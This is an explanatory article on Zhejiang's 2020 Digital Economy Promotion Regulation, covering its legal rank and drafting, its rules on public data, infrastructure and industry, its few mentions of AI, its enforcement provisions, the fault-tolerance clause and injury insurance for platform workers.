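# Zhejiang's Digital Economy Promotion Regulation of 2020

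## What the Regulation is and how it was drafted

The Zhejiang Digital Economy Promotion Regulation (浙江省数字经济促进条例, "the Regulation") is a law of Zhejiang, a province on China's east coast whose companies include Alibaba and NetEase. It has 62 articles in nine chapters. A minority of the articles bind companies. Most direct governments in the province to plan, build, fund or support things such as telecoms networks, data sharing, the software industry or the use of digital technology in factories and public offices.

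The Standing Committee of the 13th Zhejiang Provincial People's Congress passed the Regulation at its 26th session on 24 December 2020, and it took effect on 1 March 2021. The official text, 浙江省人民代表大会常务委员会's *浙江省数字经济促进条例* (2020), gives both dates. The people's congress is the provincial legislature, which meets in full for a few days a year and leaves most lawmaking to the Standing Committee, a smaller body that sits throughout the year. The full congress did not vote on the Regulation, but its deputies discussed it a month later when they reviewed the Standing Committee's annual report. They repeatedly named it as a highlight of the year, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang lawmakers review provincial legislative work* (2021).

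When the Regulation took effect, its Article 62 repealed an older provincial statute, the Informatization Promotion Regulation (浙江省信息化促进条例). "Informatization" is the official Chinese term for the spread of computers and networks through the economy and government.

### Legal rank and limits

The Regulation is a local regulation (地方性法规), a binding rule passed by a local people's congress or its standing committee. A provincial regulation ranks below the Constitution, the laws of the national legislature and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. It ranks above the rules that the provincial government issues on its own authority and the regulations of cities within the province. City regulations need the province's approval. For example, Hangzhou, the provincial capital, passed a regulation on data trading in October 2024 but could not publish it until the provincial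 Standing Committee approved it that December, according to the announcement printed with 杭州市人民代表大会常务委员会's *杭州市数据流通交易促进条例* (2024).

China's Legislation Law, whose articles were renumbered in 2023, sets out who may legislate on what. In the version in force in 2020, Article 72 (now Article 80 for provinces) let a provincial congress or its standing committee make regulations to suit local conditions, provided that they did not contradict the Constitution, national laws or administrative regulations. Article 73 (now Article 82) let provinces legislate on subjects that the national authorities had not yet regulated. Once a national law or administrative regulation takes effect, any local provision that conflicts with it becomes void, and the local legislature must amend or repeal it. This would apply to any conflicting provisions in Zhejiang's regulation if the national Digital Economy Promotion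 Law, still in preparation, came into force.

Article 8, now Article 11, listed the matters that only national law may settle. They include crimes and punishments, the basic tax system, the basic rules of civil law, and the basic systems of the economy, public finance, customs, banking and foreign trade. In *央地互动视角下我国数字经济立法之优化*, a study of how central and local lawmaking interact, the legal scholar 宋 (2025) argues that this list does not cover the law of the digital economy, so provinces may create it. The argument holds for rules that promote the digital economy, but much less for rules that create property rights. 宋 also describes how Shenzhen's legislators drafted new rights over personal and public data but had to delete them, because only the national legislature may set the basic rules of civil law.

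Zhejiang's legislators defined public data and specified who must share it, but they created no ownership right in data. They were similarly cautious about tax. Article 51 requires governments to carry out the tax and fee reliefs that national and provincial rules already grant, but it adds no new tax break. The real power over competition law also lies with the central government. Article 43 forbids digital businesses to abuse a dominant market position, which the national Anti-Monopoly Law already forbade. On the day the Standing Committee voted, the national market regulator announced that it was investigating Alibaba under that law.

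### Definition, chapters and departments

Article 2 defines the digital economy as a new form of economy with data resources as its key factor of production and modern information networks as its main carrier. Under this definition, the combined use of information and communication technologies and the digital transformation of every factor of production drive the digital economy, which should bring higher efficiency and a better economic structure. The wording is close to the definition G20 governments endorsed at their 2016 Hangzhou summit, which also combined digitised information, networks and communication technology.

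The definition is so broad that it has no clear limit. It covers a software company, but also whatever part of a textile mill's output is attributed to its networked machines. Figures for 2019 therefore differ widely depending on what is counted. Xinhua's *China's Yangtze River Delta region eyes high-quality dev. of digital economy* (2020) put the value added of Zhejiang's digital economy at 2.7 trillion yuan, or 43.3% of provincial GDP. Xinhua's *China's Zhejiang legislates for digital economy development* (2020) gives the provincial statistics bureau's figure for the "core industries" alone, meaning those that make digital products or provide digital services, as 622.9 billion yuan, about a tenth of GDP. The larger figure is less certain because it depends on an estimate of how much digital technology contributes to older industries. Under Article 8, the economy and information technology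 department must draw up a catalogue of the core industries with the statisticians and regularly publish the main indicators.

Article 2 also extends the Regulation beyond the economy to related efforts to build a "digital government" and "digital society", which is why the sixth chapter is long.

| Chapter | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General provisions | 1–9 | Purpose, definition, departments, plans, standards, statistics |
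| 2. Digital infrastructure | 10–17 | Networks, data centres, room for telecoms equipment in new buildings |
| 3. Data resources | 18–22 | Public data, sharing and opening, data security |
| 4. Digital industrialization | 23–27 | Industries that produce digital technology |
| 5. Industrial digitalization | 28–35 | Digital technology in manufacturing, farming and services |
| 6. Digitalization of governance | 36–46 | Online government, smart cities, supervision, platforms |
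| 7. Incentives and safeguards | 47–58 | Funds, procurement, finance, talent, platform workers, tolerance of mistakes |
| 8. Legal liability | 59–61 | Fines and disciplinary measures |
| 9. Supplementary provision | 62 | Entry into force and repeal |

Article 5 divides the work between two sets of departments. The provincial economy and information technology department promotes, coordinates and supervises the development of the digital economy across Zhejiang. Its city and county counterparts do the same locally, unless the local government picks another department. The provincial department also drafts the development plan and submits it to the provincial government for approval. The departments in charge of data development organise and coordinate the management of public data and promote the government's own digital transformation. In 2020, the provincial department with this role was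 the Big Data Development Administration, set up in 2018.

Because the work is split in this way, much depends on coordination. Fang Xingdong, an internet scholar at the Communication University of Zhejiang, told Xinhua that the Regulation motivates agencies across the province to link up, and called this a first in the country. The legal basis is weaker than his praise suggests. Article 4 requires every government from county level upward to set up a coordination mechanism and include digital economy indicators in its performance reviews, but it does not specify who belongs to the mechanism or what happens when departments disagree.

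### Why Zhejiang legislated in 2020

The digital economy was already a large part of Zhejiang's economy when legislators wrote the Regulation in 2020. The province had made it the "No 1 Project" of its industrial development in 2018, two years before the Regulation, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang strides into new era of digital economy* (2019). The sector's value added has grown by at least 10% every year since 2014 and passed 5 trillion yuan in 2025, about 55% of GDP, as 夏 and 郑 (2026) reported for the newspaper Zhejiang Daily in *浙江规上工业企业数字化2.0及以上水平占比超六成*.

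Two national policies then gave them an occasion. In October 2019, during the World Internet Conference at Wuzhen in Zhejiang, the central authorities launched six pilot areas for the digital economy: Zhejiang, Fujian, Guangdong, Sichuan, Chongqing and the Xiongan New Area in Hebei (Fan 2019, *Pilot areas launched to support digital economy*). They were to try out new ways of allocating resources and circulating what the planners called the "elements" of the digital economy. A sentence in the plan also encouraged them to explore local regulations. 宋 calls it the institutional basis for bold lawmaking in the pilot areas and says nothing like it had appeared for earlier kinds of pilot zone.

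The sentence added nothing legally, since the Legislation Law already gave Zhejiang the power, but it had political value. 宋 observes that local legislatures in China tend to copy one another for fear of contradicting a higher rule. An invitation from the central authorities lowers that risk.

The second policy came in March 2020, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued their opinions on markets for production factors. The opinions listed data with land, labour, capital and technology as factors that markets should help allocate. 宋 names Zhejiang among the places that sped up their data and digital economy legislation in response. The Regulation clearly reflects the policy in Article 2, which makes data the key factor of production, and in Article 18, which calls for a market in data. 宋 says the Regulation's content and layout rest directly on national policy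 and in part restate it.

None of this fully explains why Zhejiang in particular legislated. Six regions had received the same encouragement, and the policy on production factors applied to the whole country. The size of Zhejiang's digital sector is one plausible reason, and the replacement of an ageing informatization statute may be another. Rivalry between provinces is also plausible. According to 宋, a province that legislates early can hope for high-tech investment and recognition from its superiors. But this is a general theory of Chinese local government, and the article offers no direct evidence about the motives of Zhejiang's legislators.

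### The drafting record

The Standing Committee's announcement gives the session and date of the Regulation's adoption but nothing about earlier stages. No draft, official explanation, reading date or consultation notice has been found. Such documents may well exist, since standing committees in China usually print the explanation of a bill in their gazettes. But it is not yet established who wrote the draft, how many readings it had, what part the public played or what changed between versions.

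If Zhejiang followed its usual practice in 2020, the economy and information technology department probably wrote the first draft of the Regulation, because Article 5 gives it the leading role. 浙江省人民政府办公厅's *浙江省人民政府2023年立法工作计划* (2023), the provincial government's legislative plan for that year, assigns each bill to a department and sets a month for its first reading in the Standing Committee. For example, the commerce department was to draft a regulation on household services for July, and the audit department a revised audit regulation for May. The plan for 2020 would show which department was assigned the Regulation, but it has not been found.

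The drafters evidently drew on China's Civil Code, which the national legislature had passed in May 2020. Article 19 lists the things people do with data (collecting, storing, using, processing, transmitting, providing and disclosing) in the same terms and order as the code's article on personal information. The drafters also wrote existing programmes into law. Article 37 refers to "run at most once" (最多跑一次), Zhejiang's campaign to let people finish official business in a single visit, and Article 40 refers to the "city brain", a data platform for running a city.

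The drafters may have added or reworded Article 46 in the final weeks before the vote. The article requires governments to keep traditional services alongside digital ones for older people and others who struggle with smart technology, and it names travel, medical care, shopping, entertainment and official business. In November 2020, a month before the vote, the State Council's general office had issued a plan on the same problem, with a very similar list. Without an earlier draft to compare, this is a guess.

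### The claim to be first

Official media presented the Regulation as a national first from the start. Xinhua wrote that it made Zhejiang the first provincial-level region to legislate for the development of the digital economy, and China Daily's *Zhejiang leads China in digital economy* repeated the claim. Feng's *Zhejiang province approves China's first local law focusing on the digital economy*, published in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, also repeated it and quoted a Hangzhou cloud computing executive who expected other regions to follow. 宋, writing several years later, agrees that it was the country's first digital economy promotion statute.

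The claim is correct in that narrow form, but provincial laws on data are older. Guizhou, a poorer inland province that was relying on data centres for its development, passed a regulation to promote the development and application of big data in January 2016. It covered industry support, the sharing and opening of public data, and data security, as Zhejiang's regulation later did. Tianjin passed a big-data regulation in 2018 and Hainan in 2019. 宋 counts nearly twenty local enactments on government data and information in the short period after the State Council issued rules on sharing government information in 2016. A photo caption in Feng's article wrongly calls Zhejiang's regulation the first regional law focusing on public data. Guizhou had passed a regulation devoted to the sharing and opening of government data in September 2020, three months before Zhejiang's vote.

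In December 2020, the Regulation's subject and scope were new. Guizhou's earlier statute covered data and the industry that handles it, while Zhejiang's covered the whole economy, with separate chapters on the industries that make digital technology, the industries that adopt it, and the government's own use of it. Like the earlier big-data regulations, it is a provincial statute that mostly directs officials to support an activity, with a short chapter on liability at the end.

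The 2020 text appears to still be in force without amendment. The economy and information technology department's website carried it unchanged in late 2023, and news coverage has shown no amendment since. Neither fact is conclusive, because Chinese government websites often leave the original text up after a law changes. Readers can confirm the current wording in the national database of laws and regulations, which the national legislature maintains.

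## What it says about data, infrastructure, industry and AI

Three Chinese verbs determine how binding each article of the Regulation is. 应当 ("must") imposes a duty, 可以 ("may") grants a power, and 鼓励 ("encourage") does neither. The articles on data, infrastructure and industry mostly use 鼓励 for companies.

### Data in the 2020 text

Article 18 covers "data resources", meaning collections of electronic data that are original, machine-readable and suitable for reuse by society. A raw table of bus arrival times would qualify, but a consultant's report on those times probably would not, because it is not original data.

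The article splits data resources into public and non-public data. Public data is what state organs, and organisations with legal authority to manage public affairs, obtain while performing their duties or providing public services. Other laws and regulations can add to this category. The article does not separately define non-public data, which covers everything else.

Under Article 20, public bodies must share public data with one another in line with the applicable rules, but a body that receives shared data may use it only for its own duties. For example, a housing bureau that obtains income records to check who qualifies for a subsidised flat could not reuse them for an unrelated project. Public bodies must also open public data to the public, taking account of demand and sorting the data by type and sensitivity.

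The body that collects the data is responsible for its truth, accuracy and completeness. If the public data department finds errors or gaps in the data, or conflicts between two bodies' records, it may set a deadline by which the collecting body must check and correct the data. The article does not give the person whose record is wrong a right to require a correction.

Article 20 leaves the details of sharing and opening public data to other rules. The provincial government had already issued interim measures on opening public data in June 2020. According to the Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang unveils guideline to regulate public data accessibility* (2020), the measures sort data by risk into three classes, with unconditional, limited or prohibited access. They give priority to fields such as public safety and healthcare.

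The regulation is much less strict about companies' own data. Article 21 directs governments to guide companies towards opening it, for example through industrial policy or private investment, and encourages companies to offer data products on the public data platforms, but companies do not have to open their data. Their binding duties concern how they handle data. Article 19 requires anyone who collects or uses data to do so lawfully and only as far as necessary, and Article 22 requires network operators to keep it secure.

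The two kinds of data are hard to tell apart when a city bus operator records where passengers tap their cards. The operator is usually a city-owned company that provides a public service, but Article 18 also requires legal authority to manage public affairs, which a bus company normally lacks. Under the 2020 text alone, its trip records were therefore probably not public data unless another law included them. The transport bureau's copy of the same records would be public data, because a state organ had obtained it in the course of its duties.

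A ride-hailing company's trip records are non-public data, since the company is an ordinary business. But national rules require ride-hailing platforms to send operating data to transport regulators, and the regulators' copy is public data, though that doesn't make it open to everyone. Trip records can reveal where people live and work, so a regulator would have to remove the personal details before publishing the data, or withhold it.

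### How later rules filled the gaps

The Zhejiang Public Data Regulation (浙江省公共数据条例) settled the bus operator's case. The full provincial congress passed it on 21 January 2022, and it took effect that March. Hangzhou's detailed rules under it (杭州市数据资源管理局, *杭州市公共数据开放工作实施细则*, 2024) treat companies that run water, power, gas and public transport services as public bodies responsible for opening their data. The list ends in "and the like" and does not name ride-hailing companies. They probably fall outside it, because a 2024 State Council regulation defines urban public transport by its approved routes, stops, timetables and fares, which ride-hailing cars do not have.

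Some public data is useful to business but too sensitive to publish. The province created a system of licensed operation for such data, set out in 浙江省人民政府办公厅's *浙江省公共数据授权运营管理办法（试行）* (2023). Governments at county level and above may license an organisation to process public data and offer the resulting products to others. The raw data stays inside the secure system, and governments may not license data that the rules bar from being opened to the public. One such product, from the Hangzhou blockchain company 趣链, lets people authorise insurers to use their personal data, according to 浙江日报's *数据“变现”，浙江先行一步* (2026).

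The 2020 Regulation also left open what a company may do with the data it holds. Hangzhou's data-trading regulation, in force since 1 March 2025, answers this for the city. Without granting ownership, it protects the interests of those who hold, use and trade data:

| Who | What the Hangzhou regulation gives them |
|---|---|
| A company whose lawful processing substantially affects the data's content or value | It may hold, use and trade the result, unless a law or contract provides otherwise (Article 11) |
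| A contractor that processes data for someone else | No right to use or trade the data, unless a law or contract provides otherwise (Article 12) |
| Those whose activity helped to generate the data | They may obtain the data, or copy and transfer it (Article 9) |

Under these rules, the ride-hailing company could sell a traffic analysis built on its trip records if it stayed within the limits of its passengers' consent, but the cloud company that stored the records for it could not. Passengers could ask for a copy of their own trip records.

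Even the Hangzhou regulation does not require companies to share data. Article 16 encourages state-owned companies, industry leaders and platforms to exchange data with smaller firms on fair terms. The draft published for comment in September 2024 had a chapter on pricing data and dividing the income, but the final text drops that chapter and has no rule on pricing. It keeps one article on income, which follows the principle that those who invest and contribute should benefit.

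Companies can also register their data on a platform that Zhejiang opened in April 2023. *Efforts to protect IPR in data ramped up in Zhejiang* (Ma, 2023) cites an official of the provincial intellectual property office, who said a registration certificate could serve as preliminary proof in trades and disputes. By June 2026 the province had issued more than 24,000 certificates, over 70% of the national total, according to 浙江日报.

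By July 2026 Zhejiang had opened 44,000 machine-readable public datasets without conditions, according to 浙江在线's *浙江启动上百个高质量数据集重点项目建设* (2026). Public data also had 86 licensed uses, according to 施's *浙江加快打造人工智能创新发展高地* (2026). The broadcaster 中国蓝新闻, in *浙江经济半年报* (2026), put the number of open records at more than 77 billion. The dataset and record counts measure what the province has published, and people may use little of it.

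Private data circulates much less. The kitchen-appliance maker 老板电器 (Robam) has listed its recipe, customer-service and equipment data on Hangzhou's data exchange, but buyers for such data can be hard to find. 施 and 王 (2026), in *数据资源，如何供得出、流得动、用得好*, found that many companies produce data to train robots but few are willing to pay for it. They also cite a Fudan University report that data exchanges across China perform poorly and that some have had to manufacture trades.

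Hospitals hold some of the most valuable data but have little reason to release it. A data entrepreneur told 施 and 王 that one leading hospital had 136 separate data systems. Cleaning the records costs money, and nobody has settled how to share the income.

In August 2026 a state-owned steel group founded the Zhejiang Data Group (浙江省数据集团), with registered capital of 2 billion yuan, partly to overcome such barriers. The company will manage licensed public data for the whole province. Its general manager told 每日商报, in *为全省数据要素配上总接口* (2026), that it would combine anonymised data from more than 1,500 medical institutions so that a small AI company would not have to approach hospitals one by one.

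### Infrastructure

Article 10 defines digital infrastructure as public facilities that provide basic information services, such as sensing, transmission, storage and computing. It names five main kinds without defining them. The explanations below rely on ordinary Chinese planning usage:

| Kind | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| Information networks | Mobile networks, fibre and satellite links |
| Computing power | Data centres and computing centres |
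| New technology | Shared facilities for technologies such as AI and blockchain |
| Integrated infrastructure | Roads, power grids and other older systems with digital controls |
| Information security | Systems that protect networks and data |

Articles 11, 15 and 16 link the provincial plan for digital infrastructure to individual building plots. Suppose a city needs a mobile base station where a developer will build flats. The provincial economy and information technology department first writes a digital infrastructure plan for all of Zhejiang. The city's department uses this to write a construction plan, which must fit the city's overall land-use plan and its transport and power plans. Planners then provide for the site in the area's detailed land-use plan.

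Before the city grants the right to use the plot, the natural resources department must write the requirement into the planning conditions. National planning law makes these conditions part of the land contract, so the developer knows them before committing. The developer must then provide the space and supporting equipment. This is the only duty in the Regulation with its own fine.

The plans should run "moderately ahead" of demand and avoid duplicate construction. These aims can conflict because a data centre built early may stand half empty. Article 12 also requires governments to improve networks in mountain areas and on islands, where operators have less commercial reason to build.

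Article 17 requires public institutions, and the owners, managers and users of public places and facilities, to support telecoms construction. They must open buildings, green spaces and poles to telecoms equipment as national and provincial rules provide. It also bans entry fees, cost-sharing charges and other unreasonable fees.

The regulation does not define "unreasonable", which leaves room for dispute. A railway station that charged an operator just to let its engineers in would clearly break the rule. Billing the operator for the electricity its equipment used probably would not, since that recovers a real cost. Rent for a rooftop is harder to judge, because a high enough rent could have the same effect as an entry fee. The shared areas of a private housing estate may not count as a "public place", because they belong to the residents.

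### The industries that make digital technology and those that use it

Article 23 defines digital industrialization as the growth of industries such as electronics manufacturing, software, telecoms and internet services through the commercial use of information technology. Article 28 defines industrial digitalization as the use of that technology to transform manufacturing, farming and services and raise their productivity.

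A cloud company that sells an AI model for textile design is doing business in digital industrialization. A mill that uses the model to design cloth is still a textile company, and its use of the model counts as industrial digitalization.

Keqiao, a textile district in Shaoxing, has such a model, called "AI布" ("AI cloth"). According to 夏 and 郑, mills can now find a fabric within minutes, and a design that once took a person at least three days now takes a few minutes. About 30% of the district's dyeing firms use the model, as do more than 500 companies outside the province. These figures show how widely the model is used, but not whether it has made its users more profitable.

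The cloud company benefits mainly from Articles 24 to 27. Under Article 25, governments are to prioritise eight industries, including integrated circuits, high-end software and digital security equipment. Article 26 requires them to support laboratories and other research centres. It also requires organisations that buy large scientific instruments with public money to share them with outside researchers and companies. Article 27 adds support for start-ups and for a mix of large and small firms.

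Article 29 is the main provision for factories. The economy and information technology departments must promote upgrades to equipment, production lines, workshops and whole factories. Governments must also support industrial internet platforms, which connect machines and business software so that a factory can monitor production or coordinate with its suppliers. The article covers platforms for a single company, a supply chain, an industry or a region.

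Small firms often cannot afford such systems or the staff to run them. Article 29 therefore directs governments to lower the cost of using the industrial internet for small and medium-sized firms. Article 34 encourages platforms and specialist service companies to work with small firms and offer solutions for each industry. Under Article 35, governments must improve the digital facilities of industrial parks, which many small firms can share. These articles neither require small firms to modernise nor entitle them to a particular subsidy.

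The two chapters overlap in practice. The cloud company makes digital technology, but it also qualifies for encouragement under Article 34, in the chapter on industrial digitalization, because it helps other companies modernise. A mill that developed its own design software and sold it to competitors would also fall under both chapters. The definitions therefore work better for activities than for whole companies.

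Recent factory projects go well beyond the software and cloud services that the 2020 text emphasises. At a car-parts factory in Hangzhou, 15 humanoid robots load parts with a success rate of 98%, according to 浙江日报's *浙江深化“数字浙江”建设 打造人工智能创新发展高地* (2026). The company's chairman said the robots were still less productive than experienced workers but learned very fast.

The chapter also covers farming, tourism, finance and online commerce, mostly in the same promotional terms. Article 32 is somewhat firmer about mobile payment, which public bodies must promote when they provide public services, though private businesses are only encouraged to do so.

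### Support tools

Articles 47 to 53 list the means of support. Article 47 has the provincial government set up an investment fund for major digital economy projects, but does not specify its size or how projects are chosen. Article 48 requires governments to set aside public money for research and for digital companies, also without specifying an amount. Article 49 allows local science departments to issue innovation vouchers, which companies can spend on services such as testing, design and training anywhere in Zhejiang.

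Article 50 helps companies find a first customer. A new machine or program has no sales record, which can put it at a disadvantage against established products in an open tender. The article lets public buyers purchase the first set of a machine, the first batch of a product or the first version of a program without open tender, even above the value at which open tender is normally compulsory. They still need approval, as national procurement law already required in such cases. The article therefore encourages officials to use an existing exception but does little to widen it.

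Under Article 52, banks and other lenders "must" support projects that fit national and provincial policy, but the article sets no lending target or interest rate. A bank could comply in many ways, and a company it turned down would struggle to show a breach.

Governments must also give the digital economy priority for land, power connections, energy quotas and radio spectrum (Article 53). Energy quotas matter most to data centres, which use a lot of electricity. The province has less control over spectrum, because national authorities allocate it. The article sets no criteria for choosing between a data centre and, for example, a chemical plant that would employ more people.

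### Artificial intelligence

The Regulation names artificial intelligence in only three articles. Article 11 lists it among the new kinds of infrastructure that plans should emphasise. Article 25 directs governments to promote the integration of AI, cloud computing, big data and the internet of things with other industries. Article 50 allows the province to add AI products and services to its central purchasing catalogue.

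Legislators in 2020 treated AI as a technology for other industries to adopt. They did not include it among the eight priority industries in Article 25, although they listed "intelligent computing" as an industry.

The Regulation sets no AI-specific duties on safety, algorithms or liability. It does not require developers to test a model before release or explain how it reaches its results. A company that trains a model on personal data must still collect that data lawfully under the general rule in Article 19. If the textile model recommends the wrong dye recipe and ruins a batch of cloth, the Regulation has no rule on whether the cloud company or the mill should bear the loss. That would depend on their contract and on national civil law.

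By 2025, Zhejiang's core AI companies had annual revenue of 713.1 billion yuan, up 20% from the year before, according to 人民日报's *活力中国调研行｜浙江人工智能核心产业何以实现超7000亿元营收？* (2026). In the first eight months of 2026, the larger companies took in 582.87 billion yuan, 26.9% more than a year earlier, and the number of core companies reached 2,112, according to 浙江日报's *前8个月，浙江规上人工智能核心产业营收5828.7亿元* (2026). This count covers the industry from chips and models to AI agents and application services. Revenue includes the cost of everything these companies buy from others, so comparing it directly with GDP overstates their share of the economy.

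Computing capacity reached 197 EFLOPS (197 billion billion calculations per second) at the end of September 2026, according to 浙江日报. 夏 and 郑 give about 187 EFLOPS for "intelligent" computing, the part suited to AI. The province's 2030 targets are 450 EFLOPS of intelligent computing and 1.2 trillion yuan in revenue from the larger core AI companies.

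## What can be enforced and what the results show

Chinese lawyers classify the Regulation as promotion-type legislation (促进型立法), which mainly directs government to support an activity. The more familiar management-type legislation, such as a food safety law, controls conduct through duties and penalties. According to 宋, the promotion type emerged in the 1990s as a remedy for market failure.

The Regulation uses 应当 ("must") 97 times and 鼓励 ("encourage") 18 times. Only about a dozen of the 97 apply to anyone outside government, such as developers, telecoms operators, banks and online platforms. Most of the others require officials to "promote", "support" or "strengthen" something, and it is hard to prove that an official has failed to do so.

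| Type of clause | Examples | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty with a penalty | Telecoms facilities in new buildings (Article 16); sharing and correcting public data (Article 20) | A fine for developers (Article 60), discipline for officials (Article 61) |
| Duty without its own penalty | No entry fees for telecoms engineers (Article 17); bank support for digital projects (Article 52) | Only national law can supply a penalty (Article 59) |
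| Permission | Innovation vouchers (Article 49); injury insurance for couriers (Article 57) | Nothing |
| Encouragement | Moving company systems to the cloud (Article 29); online dispute procedures on platforms (Article 44) | Nothing |

Some of the permissions have legal effect. Under Article 38, for example, agencies may use electronic monitoring records as evidence against a suspected offender if they collect, preserve and verify the records according to the usual rules of evidence.

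### The fine for missing telecoms facilities

Article 60 sets the fine for developers that neglect the telecoms duty in Article 16. The duty covers the base-station site, equipment room, ducts, power lines, lightning protection and earthing, all built to national and provincial standards. These facilities must be designed, built and accepted alongside the main building.

The local housing and construction department must first order the developer to correct this by a deadline. The developer is fined only if it misses the deadline, and the fine is between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan. The article has no criteria for choosing an amount within that range and no daily fine for further delay.

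The maximum fine is far below the price of an ordinary flat in Hangzhou, so some developers might prefer paying it to complying. Final acceptance probably puts more pressure on them, because national construction law forbids handing over a building that has not passed it.

The fine in Article 60 covers only new and extended buildings, although Article 16 requires the same facilities when old housing estates are renovated. If planning officials forget to include the requirement in the planning conditions, the developer could also argue that it had no notice, even though its duty follows from the detailed plan.

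Zhejiang had 15,770 5G base stations at the end of 2019, according to 洪 and 江's *浙江5G基站超15000个 多领域推进信息基础设施建设*. By December 2023 it had about 220,000, or more than 33 for every 10,000 residents, according to Xinhua's *China's Zhejiang boasts over 220,000 5G base stations* (2023). Operators were building 5G networks across China in those years, so the increase is weak evidence of Article 16's effect.

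### Discipline for officials and referral to national law

Article 61 applies to government departments, other public bodies and their staff. It covers four kinds of misconduct:

- falsifying the main digital economy statistics, or telling someone else to
- failing to share or open public data as the rules require
- failing to check and correct public data
- other neglect of duty, abuse of power or favouritism

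The competent authority orders the offender to correct the problem. In serious cases it also disciplines the managers and staff directly responsible, with sanctions ranging from a warning to dismissal under national law. A company can complain that a department has withheld a dataset it needs, but the article gives the company no right to the data.

The rule on statistics matters because Article 4 includes digital economy indicators in performance reviews, which gives local officials a reason to inflate them. Zhejiang has since passed a Statistics Regulation with much more detailed rules, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (蒋, 2026, *《浙江省统计条例》明年1月起正式施行*). It forbids governments from using rewards or subsidies to induce false reports, dictating figures to companies, or making statistics offices responsible for meeting economic targets. Statisticians may compare company reports with the companies'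 use of land, water and electricity. Statistical service firms that take part in fraud face fines of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan.

For other breaches, Article 59 refers to the penalties in national laws and administrative regulations. A competition case from Zhuji, a small city in Shaoxing, is an example. In April 2021, six weeks after the Regulation took effect, the provincial market regulator began investigating the local branches of China's three main telecoms operators and two construction companies over a suspected cartel in contracts to install fibre in housing estates. The penalty decision against China Telecom's branch, 浙江省市场监督管理局's *行政处罚决定书* (2025), came four years later. The charge rested on the national Anti-Monopoly Law, although Article 43 of the Regulation also forbids such agreements.

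Where national law has no suitable penalty, a duty in the regulation has little force. The ban on entry fees in Article 17, for example, carries no fine. Zhejiang's legislators could have added one, since national law lets provinces create fines for conduct that it does not already penalise. The regulation still goes further than Beijing's and Jiangsu's 2022 regulations, which have no chapter on liability.

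### The fault-tolerance clause

Article 58 protects officials and organisations from a negative assessment when their efforts to promote the digital economy go wrong, provided they meet all five conditions. For example, it could protect a county official who approved 80 million yuan for a data centre in 2021 if most of its racks were empty three years later.

1. **The project followed the reform direction of the state and the province.** It probably did, because Article 13 calls for efficient new data centres. The case would be weaker for a project approved after early 2022, when national planners began to steer large data centres into a few clusters.
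2. **The official broke no prohibition or mandatory rule in laws and regulations.** Splitting the building contract to avoid an open tender would rule out protection.
3. **The decision followed the legal procedure.** For a major project this can include expert advice, a risk assessment, a legal review and a collective decision. An official who approved the money alone could fail here.
4. **The official worked diligently and sought no private gain.** A serious study of demand would help, even if its forecast was wrong. A relative's stake in the construction company would be fatal.
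5. **The official acted to recover losses, remove the bad effects or prevent harm.** Leasing out the spare racks or cancelling the second phase would count. Hiding the empty racks from superiors would not.

The clause therefore protects an official who honestly misjudged demand, but only if they followed the rules and then dealt with the problem. The fifth condition could be hard to meet for an official who had moved to another post before the racks turned out to be empty.

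Article 58 does not specify who decides whether its conditions are met or what a "negative assessment" includes. The term probably covers annual reviews and promotions. Because the article is a provincial rule, it cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution or from discipline that national law requires. 宋 partly credits tolerance of local mistakes for China's lead in e-commerce and financial technology, but gives no example of such a clause protecting an official.

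### Injury insurance for drivers and couriers

China's public work-injury insurance covers people in an employment relationship. Many ride-hailing drivers and food couriers fall outside it because their legal relationship with the platform is unclear, as 张 and 陈 explain in *完善新就业形态从业者职业伤害保险制度*. Employers normally enrol their staff in work-injury insurance as part of a package with pension, medical and unemployment insurance, so a platform that bought the package would come close to admitting that it was an employer.

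Article 57 lets platforms buy work-injury insurance on its own for the drivers and couriers who take orders through them. If a platform applies, the social insurance agency must accept the application. But platforms don't have to apply, and if one doesn't, an injured courier cannot use the article to claim benefits.

The article also requires human resources departments to write rules on hours, pay and insurance for such workers. The provincial department and seven other bodies issued rules on platform workers' rights in 2021, and the island county of Shengsi cites them in its own 2022 rules. National guidance from 2021 called for similar protection, so the province might have issued its rules even without Article 57. No figures were found on how many workers platforms insured under the article.

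The central government started a separate scheme for occupational injuries in July 2022, with seven platforms in seven provinces and cities that did not include Zhejiang. Platforms pay for each order. 重庆市人力资源和社会保障局 (2025), the human resources bureau of Chongqing, lists rates of 0.01 yuan for a ride, 0.07 or 0.25 yuan for a delivery and 0.18 yuan for a local freight job. The scheme was due to cover all platforms in these three sectors during 2026.

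Unlike Article 57, the scheme obliges participating platforms to pay. Shanghai's rules require them to cover every order. According to Fujian's human resources department (福建省人力资源和社会保障厅, 2025), if a platform fails to file a claim, the worker, a close relative or a trade union can apply directly within 90 days of the accident. Fujian joined the scheme in July 2025 with a second group of provinces, but it is unclear whether Zhejiang did too.

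*新业态从业者职业伤害保险的模式选择与制度建构* (梁, 2026) compares three ways to insure these workers: work-injury insurance, commercial insurance and a new public scheme. 梁 prefers the new scheme because it does not depend on an employment relationship and, unlike commercial insurance, can be compulsory. Article 57 opens work-injury insurance to workers without a settled employment status but does not make it compulsory. According to figures 梁 cites, more than three in ten platform workers have been hurt at work, so a voluntary rule could leave many people without cover.

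### Inspections and cases

People's congresses can inspect how governments carry out a law. In 2024, for example, Hangzhou's Standing Committee inspected the application of a law and two regulations on scientific progress. According to its bulletin, *杭州人大信息* (2024), five teams that included deputies and experts visited 15 companies, universities and other institutions, and the committee heard reports from nine departments. Eight districts and counties ran parallel inspections.

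Web and news searches found no such inspection of the Regulation, no official report on its implementation and no fine under Article 60. The searches did not cover court databases or registers of administrative penalties, where a fine against a single developer would most likely appear. A lack of fines could also mean that developers obey correction orders. Article 8 requires a yearly evaluation of the digital economy, but this cannot show whether officials applied the law.

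### Criticism of promotion-type laws

宋 objects that laws of this type are vague. He counts 25 uses of 推进 ("advance") in Zhejiang's text, 22 of 促进 ("promote"), 18 of 鼓励 ("encourage"), eight of 引导 ("guide") and two of 激励 ("incentivise"), and says the text doesn't make clear how officials should do these things. A recount of the text published by the Standing Committee of the Zhejiang Provincial People's Congress gives the same numbers, but the count for 促进 includes the title, and 激励 appears only in a chapter heading, which is counted again in the table of contents. The counts are also weak evidence because they leave out the 97 uses of 应当 ("shall"), and the vagueness lies mostly in what follows that word.

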